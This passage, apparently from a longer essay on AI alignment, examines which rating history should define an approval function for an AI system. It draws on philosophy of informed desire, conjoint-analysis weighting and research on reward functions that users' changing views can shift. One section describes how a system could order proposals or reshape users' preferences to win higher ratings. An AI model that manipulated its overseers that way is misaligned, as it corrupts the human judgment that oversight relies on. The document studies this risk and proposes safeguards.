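approval(action) = sum over all *h* of *q*(*h*) × *f*(action, *h*)

The weights can make a large difference. Suppose that, as before, plan C reveals plan A's hidden shortcut, and that an overseer would give these ratings:

| What she has seen beforehand | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else in the study | 6 | 5 |
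| A routine plan | 6 | 5 |
| Plan C | 2 | 5 |
| A full briefing on both plans | 3 | 5 |

Plan A wins on first judgments. If the first three histories are equally common, A averages 4.67 and B wins. If only one plan in 20 in everyday use resembles C and the rest are routine, A averages 5.8 and wins again. After a full briefing, B wins. If a plan has to win in every history, neither A nor B qualifies.

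### First judgments as the standard

First judgments are attractive mainly because no earlier item in the study, whether chosen by a researcher or an AI system, can have influenced them. A developer can estimate a population's average first judgment by giving one-time raters the same short instructions and one plan each. A single overseer can make only one first judgment, so the developer would have to predict that person's first judgments of all the other plans, perhaps from the ratings of similar people.

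First judgments mislead when a plan has a fault that people notice only after seeing something else. The overseer gives plan A a 6 because she doesn't know about the shortcut, and she wouldn't want the system to act on that score if she knew. This is a more serious problem for an approval function than an unfamiliar scale, because a system that searches many plans will tend to find those with faults that are hard to see.

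### Equal weights or realistic ones

A uniform mix of orders doesn't favour any item by its position. It is easy to produce, because the developer only has to publish a pool of plans and shuffle it separately for each rater. But the choice of pool can still favour some items. As the example of X and Y showed, adding other strong items to the pool can change which item wins even when nobody's tastes have changed.

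Conjoint experiments on political candidates involve the same choice. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2019), in *External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, divide candidates into four kinds by party and position on abortion. The overall effect of being a woman is a weighted average of its effects among these four kinds. With invented effects, in percentage points of support, the calculation might look like this:

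| Kind of candidate | Effect of being a woman | Equal weights | Realistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, pro-choice | +4 | 25% | 60% |
| Democrat, pro-life | +1 | 25% | 5% |
| Republican, pro-choice | −1 | 25% | 5% |
| Republican, pro-life | −4 | 25% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 0 | +1.2 |

Equal weights make pro-life Democrats count as much as pro-choice Democrats, although far fewer Democrats are pro-life. *Conjoint Analysis with Population Data* (de la Cuesta et al., 2019) recommends taking the weights from the population the researcher wants to describe.

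The standard for an approval function should come from the histories that overseers encounter in their work. A developer can record what overseers see on ordinary days and show raters sequences drawn from that record. Reweighting older data is cheaper but less precise. Suppose that half the ratings in a study come after plan C and half after a routine plan, while in real use the split is 5% to 95%. The analyst would multiply the ratings after C by 0.1 and the others by 1.9. If ratings vary equally in both histories, the result is about as precise as if the study had collected 55% as many ratings in the real-use proportions.

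Realistic weights are right for political scientists, who want to describe how voters respond to the candidates they actually meet. The analogy is limited because an approval function also has to guide action. In everyday use, 95% of the ratings of plan A come from people who haven't noticed the shortcut. The average of those ratings is a poor reason to carry out A, even though it forecasts A's rating well. Realistic histories also include the end of a long shift, when an overseer may approve whatever is in front of her.

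### The informed overseer

A natural response is to ask what the overseer would say if she knew about the shortcut and everything else that matters. Philosophers have asked a similar question about well-being, and *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how their answers became more demanding. On the simplest view, something is good for a person if she desires it. But she may desire a drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so philosophers turned to what she would desire if she knew the facts. They then added that she must be able to understand those facts and have experienced every life open to her.

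Such a person might be very different from the person whose good we are trying to determine. Someone who has learned advanced mathematics may long for a difficult problem, but that doesn't make the problem good for a labourer who has never studied the subject. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because the order of experiences matters. His *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of comparing all of one's possible first kisses. After several, a person can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. If she has to live many lives in turn, the earlier ones may similarly change how she experiences and judges the later ones, which would be a carryover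 effect with whole lives as the items.

Her memory could be erased after each life, much as HCH sends each question to a new copy of a person. As Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Sobel thinks this wouldn't solve the problem, because she has to get all the memories back at the end to compare the lives. Suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook shaped by many others, may be very unlike living it, so she may not be able to judge it properly. The process might even drive her insane.

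She could instead write down a score at the end of each life, before losing her memory. But each score would come from a person with a different outlook, who might use the scale differently. Erasing her memory removes carryover from the experiences, but it doesn't give her a neutral state from which to compare them.

Sobel also objected that a person's informed self at one age may disagree with her informed self at another, and that an advisor used to a nearly perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that this verdict could reflect how far the ordinary life falls below the advisor's own rather than how good it is. That would be a contrast effect, as when a physician gives a borderline trainee a low mark after seeing three good trainees.

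Norlin (1995) summarizes a related criticism by Connie Rosati. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is fairly simple because eating one flavour doesn't change a person's tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity require different kinds of person. Rosati argued that an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality on which to base a preference.

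Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor impossible. He also points out that the argument works only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options. It might not work against a theory that requires her to know only as much as she could.

Rosati also argued that a person may not care what her informed self wants, and that her good has to connect with what she cares about. Sarch (2010) examines five of Rosati's arguments for this kind of connection and concludes that none succeeds. Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu responds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by suggesting that a person's current motives include her personal ideals.

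Muehlhauser and crazy88 offer a reply that avoids erasing memories. An AI system could simulate many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No member would have to live every life, so none could compare them all. The result would also depend on which versions are included. If most paths drive people mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. Choosing the members therefore raises the same problem as choosing the weights *q*(*h*).

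Experience doesn't always improve judgment either. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself who was addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea. He doesn't want a system to treat that as a reason to give him heroin.

### Which effects to keep

Sobel's later paper suggests a way to decide which effects of history an informed standard should remove. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have them clean their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour.

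The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires determine a person's good should correct those desires at all. People repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and if it did, there would be nothing to repair. Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. Toothpaste gives a false picture of the ice cream, so the tester has a reason to remove its effect even without knowing the right answer in advance.

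Seeing a brilliant plan first can lead an overseer to mark A down without learning anything about A, and the developer should try to remove that effect. But if she marks A down because C revealed the shortcut, she understands A better than before. Averaging her rating with those of people who missed the shortcut would discard some of what she knows.

This distinction doesn't help when a history changes what a person cares about. Shemmer imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require, so another version of the same person might learn the same facts and not convert. As a minimal test, Shemmer suggests that the informed self should be able to justify its advice to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. An overseer who has found the shortcut could probably do this by pointing to the shortcut, but a convert might persuade only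 other converts.

Christiano worries that very long reflection could change his priorities or even convince him that he is living in a simulation. He therefore prefers a limited standard, such as the opinion he would reach by thinking at his desk for a few hours on an ordinary day. He chose this reference history partly because it is easy to predict. A few hours of thought won't reveal every hidden fault, but a developer can produce something like this history.

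A developer could give overseers a few hours and a full briefing on the plans, with the parts in a different random order for each person. If the order makes little difference to the final ratings, "the informed overseer" describes a reasonably definite state, at least for that briefing. If it makes a large difference, Sobel's objection applies, and the developer has to choose between several informed overseers.

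### Agreement across histories

If the same plan wins whatever the overseer has seen, the developer doesn't have to choose weights. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposed goal for a very powerful AI system, relies on both agreement and an informed state. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the system would do what people would want if they knew what it knew and could think as fast as it could, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. They would probably agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they might not agree about pizza toppings.

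Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows that agreement can mislead when a choice changes the person who makes it. His argument uses abstract numbers, which we can apply to a woman deciding whether to stay in her village or move to a city. Positive numbers mean that she likes a life, and negative ones that she dislikes it:

| Where she ends up living | Her view of village life | Her view of city life |
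|---|---|---|
| Village | 0 | −2 |
| City | 8 | 6 |

She prefers the village wherever she lives. Yet she will be indifferent to her life if she stays there, and she will like it if she moves to the city. Bykvist concludes that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how she would feel about it while leading a different one. On that view, the city is better for her despite her preference.

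More information may not make people's preferences converge, either. Someone who wants to marry only if she will still be glad of it later may change her mind when she learns that she won't be. But someone who wants to remain honest usually wants this even if she would one day stop caring about honesty.

For plans that don't change the overseer much, agreement across histories is stronger evidence than any single history, provided the histories are really different. A developer should include some that seem likely to reverse the ranking, such as one in which a plan exposes a suspected fault. Ten histories in which nobody could have noticed the shortcut would all favour A, and their agreement would show very little.

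### When the system can change the overseer

The discussion so far has treated the overseer's history as something that happens to her or that a researcher arranges, but an AI system that proposes plans also supplies much of that history. If the system chose the order of its proposals, it could put a bad plan before the one it was trying to carry out. The contrast could raise her approval of the second plan, just as borderline trainees were rated higher when they followed poor ones.

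Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this danger with a model in which a person's rating of an action depends on her cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates it. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content, which he rates at −100 at first and at +100 once it has changed him. After three rounds, his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximizes the ratings he gives at each moment will change him. No policy is best according to both the original Bob, who would never want such content, and the changed Bob, who would always want it.

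Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Six of them correspond to different choices about whose ratings count:

| Ratings that count | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person gives at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she gives at the end | Her earlier objections don't count, however the system overcame them |
| Those of her initial state | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
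| Those she would have given over time without the system | The system can't help her improve on the views she would have reached anyway |
| Those of one state that the developer considers correct | The developer has to justify the choice of state |
| Those of every state she could reach, each of which must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

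Histories met in actual use are therefore a risky standard once the system is running, because the system can change both the ratings and the weight each history gets. First judgments are safer if they come from people who haven't used the system, and a random mix of histories is safer if the system didn't write or select the pool. An informed overseer needs a briefing from a source other than the system. Agreement across histories means little if the system has influenced the overseer in every history tested.

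A fixed standard removes the reward for changing the standard, but it doesn't stop a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either, because clickbait can win an immediate click and still leave the reader less trusting.

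Christiano expects an approval-directed agent not to manipulate its overseer's ratings, because it picks the action with the highest predicted rating instead of trying to raise future ratings. This removes one motive for manipulation, but if the agent's predictions are based on ratings that its earlier proposals influenced, it can still benefit from that influence without intending to.

Later work raises a similar concern about systems that adapt to individual users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long use gradually moves people towards preferences that serve the system's objectives, so that those objectives look like the users' own wishes. This is hard to detect from users' ratings alone, because satisfied users are also what the developer hopes to see.

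In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue against treating preferences as fixed targets. They describe asking about a preference as an intervention that helps form it, and they want developers to govern how AI systems change people's values over time. They note that schools and health services change preferences deliberately, often for good reasons. Under a fixed standard, a student's new interests would count as a mistake.

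The best compromise is probably for the developer to update the reference on a fixed schedule, using people the system hasn't influenced. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person would have changed if the system had done nothing. A developer can estimate this by randomly choosing some people to go without the system for a while. Volunteers who avoid AI would be a poor substitute, because they may have had different preferences to begin with. The comparison also becomes harder as a system spreads, since people who don't use it still talk to those who do.

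### An evaluation procedure

A developer should fix the reference before collecting any ratings by writing down who the raters are, what instructions they get, which items they may have seen, how often each history occurs and when to update the reference. Otherwise, the developer can too easily choose whichever history favours the system.

The next step is to train the approval function on ratings collected under the reference history and test it under others. A function that takes only the action as input gives the same score whatever the history, so the test is whether people agree with its rankings. New groups of raters could judge the same pairs of plans with nothing beforehand, after a random mix, after a sequence from everyday use and after a full briefing. Another group should see the sequence that most favours the system's preferred plan, to show how much the system could gain by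 choosing the order.

The developer should then report how often the better-rated plan in a pair changes between histories. Some changes will be due to chance. Suppose the true difference between two plans is 0.2 points in every history, and each group estimates it with a standard error of 0.2. Each estimate has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, so two groups will disagree about 27% of the time even though history has no effect. To estimate how often chance alone reverses a pair, the developer can split each group in half at random and compare the halves. Halves are noisier than full groups, so the comparison between histories should use halves too. If 12 pairs in 100 reverse between halves with the same history and 30 do between halves with different histories, history probably matters for a good number of pairs.

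Testing every pair this way would be expensive. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, estimating the difference between two plans with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 113 one-time raters per plan. Testing one pair under five histories would therefore take about 1,130 people and cost at least $2,800 at the prices in the earlier budget. A developer would have to test mainly a random sample of pairs, to estimate the overall rate of reversals, and the decisions with the most at stake.

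When a ranking reverses, the developer should first look for a fact that explains it. In the example at the start of this section, telling everyone about the shortcut might bring A's rating down to about 3 in every history, and B would then win under any of the five standards. If the ranking still reverses after everyone has the same facts, the function shouldn't return a winner for that pair. It also shouldn't return a winner for pairs that are too close to call, but the developer should count those separately because more ratings could settle them.

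A system that withholds a verdict can sometimes still act. It can ask the overseer, as Christiano suggests it should in high-stakes situations anyway, though her answer will have a history too. It can also check whether people rate both A and B above inaction in every history tested. If they do, the system has grounds to carry out either plan, though not to call one better than the other.
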